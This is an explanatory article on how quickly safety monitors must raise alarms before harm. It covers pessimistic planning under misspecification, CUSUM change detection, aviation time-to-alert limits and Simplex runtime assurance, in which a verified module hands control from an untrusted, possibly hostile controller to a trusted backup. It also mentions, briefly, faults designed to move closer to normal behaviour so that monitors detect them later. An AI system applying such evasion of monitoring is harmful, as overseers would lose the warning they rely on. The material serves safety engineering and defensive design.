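# Detection delay and time-to-harm: when an alarm comes early enough for a safe fallback to work

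## Why can a correct alarm come too late to help?

Detection delay is the time between when something starts to go wrong in an automated system and when a monitor raises an alarm. Time-to-harm is the time from the same starting point to the resulting damage if nothing intervenes. Engineers who design cars, chemical plants and spacecraft compare the two because an alarm prevents harm only by triggering a fallback, such as a backup controller, a stop, a reset or a person taking over. A fallback takes time to work, and if it starts too late, it won't work at all.

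The last moment when a fallback can still work usually comes well before the harm. A monitor can therefore correctly raise an alarm before any damage occurs and still be too late to prevent the accident. Software agents that plan against a list of possible worlds face the same problem, because their safety guarantees hold only if the true world is on the list.

### What pessimism guarantees

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of how the world responds to its actions. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Designers estimate those probabilities from limited data and get them somewhat wrong, so a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well under the estimated probabilities may do badly under the true ones.

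Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the usual remedy. The designer gathers all the plausible models into an uncertainty set, for example every model whose probabilities lie within some small distance of the observed frequencies. The agent then solves

max over policies π of [ min over models P in the set of R(π, P) ]

where R is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The inner minimum finds the worst model for a given policy, and the outer maximum picks the policy whose worst result is best. An agent that chooses this way is a pessimistic agent. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build a Bayesian version. Their agent ranks world-models by how probable they look after the evidence so far, keeps the top ones until they cover a fixed share of its belief (95%, say), and plans for the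 worst of those.

This caution gives the agent a guaranteed minimum. If the true environment is in the set of models the agent considers possible, the agent does at least as well as its worst-case figure. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) states the corresponding guarantee for optimisation problems, also as a conditional. Grand-Clément notes that when designers build the set from random data, the guarantee holds at least as often as the set contains the true environment. If the true environment differs from every model in the set, which is called misspecification, the guarantee doesn't apply.

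In one of Grand-Clément's toy problems, an agent chooses between two actions in every round. One leads to a good state worth 1 point and the other to a bad state worth nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The uncertainty set holds two models, one for each possibility. The agent can toss a coin to choose its first action, see which state that action leads to, and take the good action in every later round. Each round takes two steps, and with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, this policy has an expected return of about 4.29 whichever model is true.

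Now suppose the two actions swap roles after the first round and stay swapped, which neither model allows. The agent draws the wrong conclusion from its one experiment, so it lands in the bad state in every later round. Its expected return is 0.45, about a tenth of the floor, even though it made no planning error. By the end of the second round, the agent has seen a pair of outcomes that no single model in its set can produce, and a monitor that compared outcomes with models could raise an alarm at that point.

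### Why not just use a bigger set?

Sometimes that works, but it can also make the guarantee worthless. Kurtz and van Parys point out that modern machine-learning predictions are often accurate in practice, while the provable bounds on their error are extremely loose. A set large enough to contain the truth for certain is then so large that its worst case is terrible whatever the agent does.

Cohen and Hutter show the other end of the trade. They allow a class of world-models so broad (everything a computer program could simulate, roughly) that assuming it contains the truth is fairly harmless, and they accept that no real machine could do the agent's calculations. Their main safety theorem also shows exactly where the assumption enters. It covers events that have never happened before and that the models are rich enough to recognise. The probability that the agent itself ever causes such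 an event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

where β is the share of belief the agent plans against, c is a positive constant that depends on the event, and w is the probability the agent initially gave to the true world-model. Leave the truth out of the class and w is zero, so there is no bound.

The agent also cannot rely on learning from experience. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe that trial-and-error learning works only where catastrophe is impossible, and they count any irreparable harm as catastrophe, including a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. They see the same difficulty with Bayesian methods, which need a prior that contains the true world model, or something close to it, and a world simple enough for updating to be feasible.

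A runtime alarm is appealing because it needs no advance list of everything that might be true. It only has to detect that the list in use has failed. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes one way to do this, called model invalidation, in which the monitor checks whether the system model could have produced the recent behaviour. A fault is "T-detectable" if no stretch of T steps is consistent with both the healthy model and the faulty one. A window of T steps is then always enough to detect the fault, so the delay is at most 3 seconds if T is 30 and each step takes a tenth of a second. This limit applies only to faults that somebody modelled beforehand, and there may be no limit for a misspecification that nobody foresaw.

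### From onset to harm

Whether 3 seconds is fast or slow depends on what else has to happen. The sequence starts at onset, the moment from which the fault or misspecification affects behaviour. The alarm follows after the detection delay. The fallback takes effect after a further response lag. Somewhere along the way lies the recovery deadline, the last moment at which a fallback that takes effect can still prevent harm. The harm itself comes later still. The alarm is useful if

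detection delay + response lag ≤ time from onset to recovery deadline

and the easy mistake is to put time-to-harm on the right-hand side.

A driverless vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a barrier 120 metres ahead when its distance sensor starts wrongly reporting open road. Unless the vehicle brakes, it will hit the barrier 6 seconds later. The fallback is an emergency brake, which takes 0.5 seconds to engage after an alarm and then slows the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second. Once the brake engages, the vehicle needs 40 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2 seconds at its original speed.

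| Event | Time after onset | Distance to barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 0 s | 120 m |
| Latest useful alarm | 3.5 s | 50 m |
| Recovery deadline (brakes must engage by now) | 4 s | 40 m |
| Harm, if nothing intervenes | 6 s | 0 m |

Detection may therefore take at most 6 − 2 − 0.5 = 3.5 seconds. An alarm at 4 seconds is correct, and sounds a full 2 seconds before the impact it warns of, and the vehicle still hits the barrier at 10 metres per second. An alarm at 5 seconds barely matters: the vehicle hits at about 17 metres per second instead of 20. (So lateness is a matter of degree where harm is. A slower crash is a better crash. But the condition for avoiding the crash altogether is a sharp one.)

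The recovery deadline depends on the fault, the fallback and the circumstances. On a slippery road where braking slows the same vehicle by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 100 metres to stop. Time-to-harm is unchanged, but the recovery deadline moves from 4 seconds to 1 second, and the monitor has half a second to detect the fault.

Xu, Chen and colleagues describe the same problem more generally in *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They call a state recoverable if some sequence of control commands can steer the system from that state to a target state without leaving the safe region. In their example, an attacker feeds a controller false sensor readings, which makes the system drift. One detector catches the attack early enough for the recovery controller to bring the system back. A less sensitive detector catches the same attack some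 steps later. Its alarm still counts as a success by accuracy, the usual standard for detectors, but the system passes through the unsafe region even though the recovery controller starts up as designed.

The response lag can also include delays that are easy to overlook. *Fault Management Metrics*, a paper on spacecraft by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, describes a race between the spreading effects of a failure and the response to it, and counts the time for detection, diagnosis, decision and response. In one of its examples, a spacecraft's actuator does not move. The software swaps in the spare actuator and waits to see if that helps. It doesn't, so the software swaps the control electronics and waits again, then swaps the flight computer, which works. Each wait uses up some of the time before the recovery deadline.

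### Where the clock starts and stops

Industrial standards do not always use the same names for the same intervals. Car makers use the fault tolerant time interval, which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), following the standard ISO 26262, defines as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. This is the shortest time-to-harm. The paper adds that engineers can record the time of the fault definitively, but current practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. An error in that judgement changes the time allowed for detection by the same amount. For example, if the vehicle above would actually hit the barrier after 5 seconds, the monitor has 2.5 seconds to detect the fault.

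The term used in the process industries, process safety time, is even more ambiguous. In EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, the interval ends when the hazardous event occurs. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a different part of the same family of standards, in which the interval ends when action must be complete to prevent the event. This second definition is much closer to the recovery deadline. For the braking vehicle, the interval is 6 seconds under the first definition and 4 seconds under the second, so a designer who uses the first in place of the second gives the monitor 2 seconds too many.

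People also disagree about where to start measuring. InstMC, the British professional body for measurement and control, discusses a common rule of thumb that a safety function should respond in under half the process safety time. It measures that time from the trip point, the reading at which the safety function acts, because the initiating event may be indeterminate. This is sensible for a plant with a well-chosen trip point, but it leaves out detection delay, so designers have to account for that delay when they choose the trip point.

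Onset is particularly awkward to define for misspecification. Unlike a sensor, which breaks at some moment even if nobody knows which, a model can be wrong from the beginning, and onset may then be the first moment of deployment. Suppose a vehicle sets off down an icy hill at a speed that is safe according to its model, which was built for dry roads. The error already affects the vehicle's behaviour, but every observation so far fits the model because nothing has tested the tyres' grip. The first real evidence may come when the vehicle brakes, and the detection delay includes all the time from onset until then. A monitor also has no error-free period at the start to compare with later observations.

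### A late alarm, an unsafe fallback, and too many alarms

Even an alarm that meets the deadline does not help if the fallback cannot work. *HR-37*, a NASA requirement on fault recovery for crewed spacecraft, states in its notes that crews and software cannot detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time, and that recovery is not always possible after detection. Stopping is usually the right fallback for a large spinning motor, but Analog Devices mentions an exception, a motor on an aeroplane in flight. An unsafe fallback has no recovery deadline, because it would not have worked at any time. Some designs address timing and fallback together, notably the Simplex architecture, in which a verified switch hands control to a trusted controller while recovery is still possible.

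Making the monitor more sensitive is the right response to late alarms up to a point, but it also causes more false alarms. A monitor generally needs time to gather enough evidence to tell a real problem from ordinary noise. Xu and colleagues note that highly sensitive detectors react to environmental noise, and that a system performs worse on its recovery controller than it does normally, so needless recoveries reduce performance even when they are safe.

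Johnson and colleagues treat false alarms as a source of new failures that could not have happened without the monitor. They worked on the Space Launch System, NASA's large rocket, where the response to certain detected failures is to abort. An abort cannot be undone, so if the detector itself was the part that failed, the mission is lost unnecessarily. The driverless vehicle has a milder version of the same problem, since an emergency stop on an open road is dangerous when there is a lorry behind. Its designers can give the monitor up to 3.5 seconds to become more certain, and they have good reason to use most of that time.

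## How long does it take to gather enough evidence for an alarm?

The time a monitor needs to gather enough evidence for an alarm depends on how clearly the fault shows in the readings and how many false alarms the operators will tolerate. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s under the name of change detection, and their main result is simple enough to apply by hand.

A warehouse robot makes a convenient example. Ten times a second, it compares the wheel speed it commanded with the speed it measures. While the robot is healthy, the difference is random noise around zero, and one unit here means one standard deviation of that noise. A fault, say a worn wheel that slips, shifts the average difference to 1 and leaves the noise as it was. (The numbers are illustrative. They make the arithmetic easy and don't come from a real robot.)

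One reading is weak evidence about whether a robot is faulty. A healthy robot produces a reading above 1 about one time in six, and a faulty robot produces a reading below 0 just as often, so the monitor has to add up evidence from many readings.

### Evidence as a running total

The standard measure of evidence is the log-likelihood ratio. For a reading x it is

ln [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ]

where f₀ is the probability density of x when the system is healthy and f₁ is the density when the fault is present. The ratio is positive when the fault explains the reading better and negative when health does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Evidence from independent readings adds up, so a total of 3 nats means that the readings are e³, or about 20, times as likely under the fault as under health. For the robot, the formula simplifies to x − 0.5.

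*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, explains that this works because the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average before the fault and positive on average after it. The average gain per reading after the fault is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, written D below, which measures how easy it is to tell the two distributions apart from data. For a shift in the mean of this kind, D is half the square of the shift, so the robot's monitor gains an average of 0.5 nats per reading.

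A plain running total would still make a terrible monitor. After a healthy hour it would stand at about −18,000 nats, and a fault would need another hour just to bring it back to zero. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, solves this by resetting the total to zero whenever it goes negative:

Cₙ = max( 0, Cₙ₋₁ + ln [ f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ) ] ), starting from C₀ = 0

The monitor raises an alarm the first time Cₙ reaches a threshold h. Here are eight readings, with the fault starting at the fourth.

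| Reading | x | Evidence (x − 0.5) | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 (onset) | 1.4 | +0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.1 | +1.6 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | +1.1 | 3.8 |

With a threshold of 3.5 nats, the alarm comes at reading 8, the fifth faulty one. The resets also remove the need to guess when the fault began, because whenever the total is above zero, it equals the evidence for a fault that began at the past moment for which that evidence is strongest.

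### The price of rare false alarms

A threshold of 3.5 nats is far too low for real use, since a healthy robot would cross it by chance every 20 seconds or so. To see how high the threshold must go, pick any reading as a starting point. The chance that healthy readings from then on ever look A times as likely under the fault is at most 1/A. A false alarm at a threshold of ln A therefore takes something like A attempts. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) credits the statistician Gary Lorden with the exact version: a threshold of ln γ is enough to keep the mean time to a false alarm at γ readings or more. Once the fault begins, the total climbs by D per reading, which gives

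mean detection delay ≈ ln γ / D

E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM test in 1954. Lorden showed in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, CUSUM's delay is the shortest that any test with the same false-alarm limit can achieve. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal at every false-alarm limit. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) describes this history.

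"Optimal" here refers to Lorden's measure, which is the average delay for the worst possible onset time and the worst possible readings before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total of zero at onset. Moustakides (2008) defends this pessimistic measure in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited* on the grounds that milder measures assume the onset is independent of what the monitor has already observed. That assumption often fails. If a hard turn makes the robot's wheel slip, for example, the readings may already show the turn when the slip starts.

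Suppose the warehouse accepts one false alarm an hour, which is one per 36,000 readings. The natural logarithm of 36,000 is about 10.5, so the mean delay is 10.5 / 0.5 = 21 readings, or 2.1 seconds. If the warehouse accepts one false alarm a minute, the mean delay is about 1.3 seconds. Accepting sixty times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only 0.8 seconds, which isn't worthwhile unless the deadline is very tight.

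The size of the fault matters much more. A fault half as large gives a quarter of the evidence per reading, which raises the mean delay at the hourly setting to 8.4 seconds. A fault twice as large takes about half a second to detect. A faster sensor taking 20 readings a second would cut the original delay to 1.1 seconds, but only if the extra readings are independent. If the noise changes so slowly that only one reading in five adds new information, the original robot gets two useful readings a second and the delay is nearly 9 seconds.

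The formula is slightly conservative because its threshold, ln γ, is higher than necessary. Noonan reports a simulation with the robot's exact shift in which a threshold of 4.39 nats gave one false alarm per 500 readings, whereas the formula gives a threshold of ln 500, or 6.2 nats. By Noonan's more accurate approximation, the hourly setting needs about 8.6 nats, which would cut the mean delay to roughly 1.7 seconds. The simpler formula's 10.5 nats is close enough for the comparisons below.

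### Why the mean is the wrong target

The delay varies around its mean of 2.1 seconds because noise hides the fault for a while in some runs. The inverse Gaussian distribution, which describes how long a steady drift with random jitter takes to reach a fixed level, approximates the spread. It leaves out the resets to zero and treats time as continuous. At the hourly setting, the 99th percentile is about 5.1 seconds, so one fault in a hundred takes longer than that to detect.

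Now suppose that the robot's recovery deadline, less the response lag, leaves 3 seconds for detection.

| False alarms | Threshold | Mean delay | 99th percentile | Alarms later than 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a minute | 6.4 nats | 1.3 s | 3.7 s | 3% |
| One an hour | 10.5 nats | 2.1 s | 5.1 s | 15% |
| One a day | 13.7 nats | 2.7 s | 6.0 s | 33% |

At the daily setting, a third of the alarms would come too late. A designer who checked only the mean delays would still approve all three settings, because each mean is under 3 seconds. Allowing a false alarm every minute instead of every hour also looks better in this table than it did before, because it cuts late alarms from 15% to 3%.

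The mean delay can also fall without preventing any more harm. This happens when a detector catches an obvious fault after half a second instead of a full second, or raises an alarm after 6 seconds instead of 10 when both are too late to be useful.

Averages can also mislead about false alarms. If false alarms arrive at random with a mean of one an hour, a given hour has about a 63% chance of at least one. Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021) note in *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* that, for some tests, a long average time between false alarms doesn't guarantee a small chance of one in a given short period.

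### When a late alarm counts as a miss

Aircraft navigation already has an explicit deadline for alarms. EGNOS, the European system that corrects GPS signals and warns users when they are unreliable, must meet a time-to-alert requirement. *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* (Renazé, Bourga and colleagues) defines time-to-alert as the longest allowed time between the position error going out of tolerance and the alarm reaching the user. For Category I precision approaches, a class of instrument landing, the limit is 6 seconds, with 5.2 allotted to the system and 0.8 to the user's display. EUSPA's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023) says the service is intended for uses where lives could be in danger if users were not warned of degraded accuracy within that time.

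Up to half of the 6 seconds goes on things other than weighing evidence. Renazé and colleagues explain that the ground stations measure once a second, so up to a second can pass before the first measurement that could reveal the problem. The alert may then wait up to another second for the next broadcast slot, and the broadcast takes a second. The CUSUM formula leaves out all of these delays. Renazé and colleagues estimate that faster processing and better ground links could bring the total down to 4 seconds, and that a new short alert message could bring it close to 2.5.

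Time-to-alert starts when the position error exceeds its stated limit, which may be some time after the fault begins. A slow drift can therefore give the monitor useful evidence before the 6 seconds start, whereas a sudden jump does not.

Tartakovsky and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems of this kind call for a different goal. Instead of minimising the mean delay, the designer should maximise the probability of an alarm within a fixed window after onset, while limiting the probability of a false alarm. This belongs to the study of transient changes, which began with signals that really do disappear, such as a radar target passing out of range. The robot's fault doesn't disappear, but the deadline has the same effect, because an alarm after the window counts as a miss. (Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli (2017), in *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics*, study something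 that sounds similar but isn't: a power-line outage passes through several phases before it settles, and a detector may catch it in any of them.)

Even the best test can miss many faults when the window is short. Tartakovsky and colleagues simulated windows of random length, for which the optimal test is a slightly modified CUSUM, and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any 20 readings. For a fault of two standard deviations, twice the size of the robot's, the test raised the alarm in time in 37% of cases when the window averaged 5 readings and in 78% when it averaged 20. For a fault of 1.2 standard deviations, the figures were 15% and 56%. The proof that this test is optimal requires the window length to be random, and Tartakovsky and colleagues describe the problem for a fixed window longer than one reading as very difficult.

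In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, Tajer and Heydari (2026) find the test that, for a fixed window, has the highest success rate averaged over possible onset times. It adds up evidence only for faults that could have started within the last few readings, because an alarm about any older fault would be too late. In simulations with the robot's exact shift, a window of two readings and about one false alarm per 100 readings, their test succeeded about 19% of the time at the worst onset they tried. A simple rule that uses only the current reading succeeded 18% of the time, and CUSUM succeeded 10% of the time. CUSUM is designed to build up evidence over a much longer period than two readings.

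Some faults limit how much evidence a single reading can supply. In another of Tajer and Heydari's examples, the fault makes the readings less noisy than usual, and no reading can be more than 5 times as likely under the fault as when the system is healthy. Two readings can therefore supply at most 3.2 nats of evidence. If a CUSUM monitor starts from zero and its threshold is above 3.2 nats, it cannot raise the alarm within the window, no matter how typical of the fault the readings are.

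With longer windows, success depends less on the choice of test and more on the amount of evidence. Tajer and Heydari prove that as false alarms become rarer, the chance of success approaches certainty if the window is longer than ln γ / D by any fixed proportion. For the robot, ln γ / D is 21 readings, the same as the mean delay, so a designer can also treat the formula as the shortest window worth considering. Near-certainty requires a considerably longer window. The 3-second window is over 40% longer than 21 readings, and the robot's monitor still misses it 15% of the time at the hourly setting.

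### A limit on the slow cases

Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, start from the slow cases directly. They define latency as the smallest number of readings d such that the delay reaches d with probability at most δ_D, whenever the fault begins. With δ_D at 1%, this is essentially the 99th percentile. They also replace the mean time between false alarms with a stricter requirement, that the probability of any false alarm during a run of T readings is at most δ_F. Their lower bound, which applies to every possible test, is

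latency ≥ (1/K + o(1)) · [ ln T + ln(1/δ_F) + ln(1 − δ_F − δ_D) + o(1) ]

The o(1) terms shrink to zero as T grows. The constant K is

K = ln E₁[ f₁(X) / f₀(X) ]

where E₁ is the average over readings from the faulty system. D averages the logarithm of the ratio, whereas K takes the logarithm of the average, so a few very telling readings can make K much larger. K is never smaller than D. For the robot, K is 1 and D is 0.5.

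The bound assumes that the readings are independent, that K is finite, and that δ_F and δ_D add up to less than 1. It is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as the run becomes very long and is only a guide for a run of any particular length.

For a one-hour run of the robot with both probabilities at 1%, the bound without the o(1) terms is about 15 readings, or 1.5 seconds. This is surprisingly low, since CUSUM has a mean delay of 2.1 seconds under a much looser limit on false alarms. The likely reason is that the permitted share of late alarms appears only in the last logarithm, so raising it from 1% to 50% lowers the bound by less than one reading. The bound mostly reflects the number of readings needed to avoid false alarms, and it gives very little information about the unlucky runs that make up the 99th percentile.

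Huang and Veeravalli also simulated the robot's exact shift with runs of 5,000 to 100,000 readings, using 200,000 trials for each onset time they tested. Latency grew in proportion to ln T, as the theory predicts, but stayed well above the bound. They suspect the gap arises because the bound also covers tests designed for a known run length, while their own tests had to work without that information.

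The paper also gives an upper bound on latency, using a CUSUM test whose threshold rises slowly over time, because a fixed threshold will produce a false alarm if the run is long enough. Its formula guarantees a latency of at most about 97 readings for the one-hour run, or 9.7 seconds. By these bounds, the robot's 99th percentile could be anywhere between 1.5 and 9.7 seconds, so a designer would have to simulate the actual monitor to learn whether a 3-second deadline is safe.

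### When nobody has described the fault

So far the monitor has had a full description of the faulty readings, f₁. Under misspecification that is exactly what is missing.

One option is to guess the size of the shift. The robot's CUSUM is tuned to a shift of 1, and with a true shift of s its total gains s − 0.5 nats per reading on average. If the true shift is only 0.25, the average gain is negative, so the total tends to fall even though the fault is present. The alarm then goes off only when noise happens to push the total over the threshold, which takes about two and a half minutes on average at the hourly setting, compared with about 34 seconds for a CUSUM tuned to the right shift.

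Another option is to estimate the fault from the data. A generalised likelihood ratio test checks every possible onset and uses the fault size that best fits the readings. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that such a test can achieve, to a first approximation, the same delay of ln γ / D as a test designed with the fault known in advance.

The first approximation leaves out a large penalty for not knowing the means in advance. Huang and Veeravalli analyse a version that has to learn both the healthy mean and the faulty one. By the end of the robot's one-hour run, its threshold is about 80 nats, compared with 18.5 for their CUSUM, and the guaranteed latency rises from 9.7 seconds to just over two minutes. Their simulations suggest that this guarantee is very loose, but the test was still slower than tests with full knowledge. It also lacks a simple update rule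 like CUSUM's, so they limited its search to the last 700 readings to keep the computation manageable.

The guarantee also requires a healthy period at the start, again just over two minutes for the robot, to establish a baseline for normal behaviour. A model that is wrong from the start has no such period, so the test would use its faulty behaviour as the baseline.

Methods that need less computation make other compromises. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) discusses tests that plug a running estimate of the fault into CUSUM. Data from before the fault distorts the estimate if it uses too many past readings, and the estimate is noisy if it uses too few. Tartakovsky and colleagues favour a moving average of a fixed number of recent readings, which for a shift like the robot's needs no estimate of the fault's size. In their simulations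 it was usually a little worse than the optimal test, but it did better when the fault lasted for a different length of time than the designer had assumed.

A monitor for a pessimistic agent faces a further difficulty, because it has a whole uncertainty set of acceptable models instead of a single f₀. It should raise the alarm only when the readings contradict all of them. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a lower limit for this situation. As false alarms become rare, the mean delay is at least

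ln γ / (smallest divergence between the true distribution and any model in the set)

The model closest to the truth takes the longest to rule out, so it determines how long it takes to gather enough evidence for an alarm. Like most of these results, the limit assumes independent readings.

A larger uncertainty set makes misspecification less likely, but any that remains can take much longer to detect, which gives the designer another reason not to make the set too big. Suppose the robot's designers decide that a constant sensor bias of up to 0.5 is acceptable and add those models to the set. A shift of 1 is then 0.5 away from the nearest acceptable model, so the evidence falls to 0.125 nats per reading, and the mean delay at the hourly setting rises from 2.1 to 8.4 seconds. If they allow a bias of up to 0.9, the delay rises to about three and a half minutes.

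Gathering enough evidence for an alarm can take arbitrarily long. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) shows that when a fault shifts the mean, the detection delay grows with the inverse square of the gap between the fault and the nearest acceptable model. An attacker could exploit this, and *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies faults that move closer to normal behaviour as the limit on false alarms becomes stricter. A designer can therefore promise a detection delay only for faults at least some chosen distance from every acceptable model.

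## How does a Simplex system decide when to switch?

A Simplex system switches to its backup when waiting for one more check could leave the backup unable to prevent harm. It doesn't need evidence that anything is faulty, so it avoids most of a statistical monitor's delay. But its designers have to know which states the backup can recover from, which is hard to work out for complicated systems.

### Three parts and three sets of states

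Engineers first used the Simplex design to upgrade control software safely on running systems, according to *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025). The design has three parts. The untrusted controller, which may be a neural network or even a human pilot, runs the system in normal operation. It performs well but is too complex to prove safe. The trusted backup is simpler and usually slower, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in certain states. The decision module checks the system at a fixed interval, called the decision period, and chooses which of the two is in control.

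Like any fallback, the backup has to take over before the recovery deadline, so the module can't wait until the system is about to enter an unsafe state. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, work with three sets of states, each inside the one before:

- Safe states, in which the system isn't violating any safety limit now.
- Recoverable states, from which the backup can take over now and keep the system safe for ever.
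- States in which the untrusted controller may carry on, because nothing it does before the next check can make the system unrecoverable.

The definition of a recoverable state has no time limit because, in general, nobody can say how long the backup will need to overcome the system's momentum.

### The switching test

The driverless vehicle is again travelling at 20 metres per second towards a barrier, but this time its distance sensor works and the driving software is the untrusted part. At this speed the vehicle needs 50 metres to stop, including the 10 metres it covers in the half-second before its brakes engage, so its state is recoverable only if the barrier is at least 50 metres away.

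A module set to brake at exactly 50 metres could act too late, because it checks the distance only once per decision period. Suppose the period is 0.1 seconds and the engine can add up to 3 metres per second every second. In the worst case, the software accelerates at the maximum rate until the next check. By then, the vehicle has travelled 2 metres, reached 20.3 metres per second and needs 51.4 metres to stop. The module should therefore order braking if the barrier is closer than about 53.4 metres. With only one check a second, that distance would be about 86 metres.

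In the general version by Yang and colleagues, the module computes at each check every state that the system could reach before the next one. The untrusted controller keeps control only if

1. every state the system could pass through during the period is safe, and
2. every state it could be in at the end of the period is recoverable.

Otherwise the module switches immediately. The first condition matters because a drone could hit a thin pole and be back in open air by the next check. The module can switch a little later if it can read the controller's current command and that command stays the same for the whole period. For example, if the driving software has ordered a steady speed, the vehicle's switching distance falls from 53.4 to 52 metres.

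### Why the test keeps the system safe

The proof uses induction over decision periods to show that the state is recoverable at every check up to and including the one at which the module switches.

The system starts in a recoverable state. Suppose the state is recoverable at some check. If the test passes, the first condition keeps the system safe until the next check, and the second makes the state at that check recoverable too. If the test fails, the backup takes over from a recoverable state, and by definition it keeps the system safe from then on. The system therefore never enters an unsafe state.

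Nothing in this argument depends on what the untrusted controller is like. It can be badly trained or misspecified, or even hostile, as long as its commands stay within the limits that the module allows for. The proof does, however, assume several things about the rest of the system:

- The module has a correct reading of the state, or at least correct bounds on it.
- Each check happens on time, and its calculations finish on time.
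- The model of the physical system, with its allowance for disturbances, covers everything the real system might do.
- The backup works as its designers proved, and takes over within the response lag they allowed for.
- The hardware doesn't fail, which Yang and colleagues say Simplex isn't meant to tolerate.

Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers assume the backup has been verified and the switch is correct. Verifying both is much of the difficulty, and the safety guarantee doesn't hold without it. A wrong model of the physical system is just as serious, because it can make unrecoverable states look recoverable.

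*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, 2024) uses a computer theorem prover to check a general version of the argument. The designer states a handover condition and must prove that the backup keeps the system safe whenever it takes over with that condition true, that the untrusted controller can't break a safety limit between checks, and that the handover condition holds whenever the switching test fails.

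Slagel and colleagues use the example of a vehicle that starts at rest some distance from a wall and can accelerate and brake equally hard. The handover condition is that the vehicle has used at most half the available distance and is slow enough to stop in the other half. They say that working through the proof was crucial to discovering a limit on the time between checks. The limit is the time the vehicle needs to reach the halfway point at full acceleration. With 80 metres available and an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 4 seconds.

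### Watching the state instead of the controller

A Simplex module only has to establish where the system is and how it is moving, whereas a misspecification alarm has to accumulate evidence first, as the warehouse robot's monitor did. The module triggers the brakes at 53 metres without determining whether the driving software has crashed or was about to brake anyway.

A badly broken controller can stay in control for hours if it happens to keep the system well inside the recoverable states. That is fine for preventing harm, but it means a Simplex system may not alert its operators to a fault until the fault becomes dangerous.

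Simplex can also fail when its reading of the state is wrong. If the vehicle's distance sensor wrongly reported open road, as in the original example, every check would pass until the vehicle hit the barrier. Detecting a false reading takes evidence, so the designer needs an ordinary alarm and a larger margin to cover its delay.

### Finding the recoverable states

For a braking vehicle, one formula gives the recoverable states. Most systems have no such formula, so engineers look for a set of states they can prove are recoverable, even if it misses some. Missing some is safe but makes the module switch earlier than it needs to.

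The oldest method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that falls whenever the backup is in control. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give an example in which a backup pulls a moving weight back towards the centre of its track. The weight is safe while its position x and speed v both lie between −1 and 1. Under the backup, the quantity

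V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

always falls until the weight comes to rest at the centre. Any state with V at most 1 therefore leads only to other states with V at most 1, and all of those are safe. On a graph of position against speed, these states form an ellipse that covers about 69% of the safe square. Some of the other 31% is recoverable too, but this function can't prove it.

For linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes, a computer can find such functions efficiently. Yang and colleagues use barrier certificates to handle some non-linear systems. A barrier certificate is a function that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the backup is in control. Since its value starts at or below zero and can't rise, the system can't enter an unsafe state. The method also works for systems that never settle down,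 such as their example of a water tank whose level keeps rising and falling. The software that searches for these functions sometimes returns wrong answers, so they use a second program to look for a state that violates these conditions.

Reachability analysis, the most widely applicable method, computes all the states that the system could reach under the backup and checks that none is unsafe. Yang and colleagues write that the computation tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables, and that the method overestimates the reachable states more the further ahead it computes. Both problems are particularly troublesome for recoverability, which has no time limit. Yang and colleagues therefore find the recoverable states with a barrier certificate, and they use reachability analysis only for the switching test, which covers only the next period.

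Another way to limit the work is to do some of it while the system is running. Engineers prove in advance that a fairly small set of states is recoverable. When the system is outside that set, the module computes whether the backup could bring it safely back in. If so, the current state is recoverable too. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combines advance analysis with reachability calculations at run time in a system that balances an inverted pendulum with limited force. This combination could verify a region more than twice as large as the earlier approach could, and the calculation ran in real time on small embedded processors. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these predictions become more sensitive to noise and less accurate the further ahead they extend.

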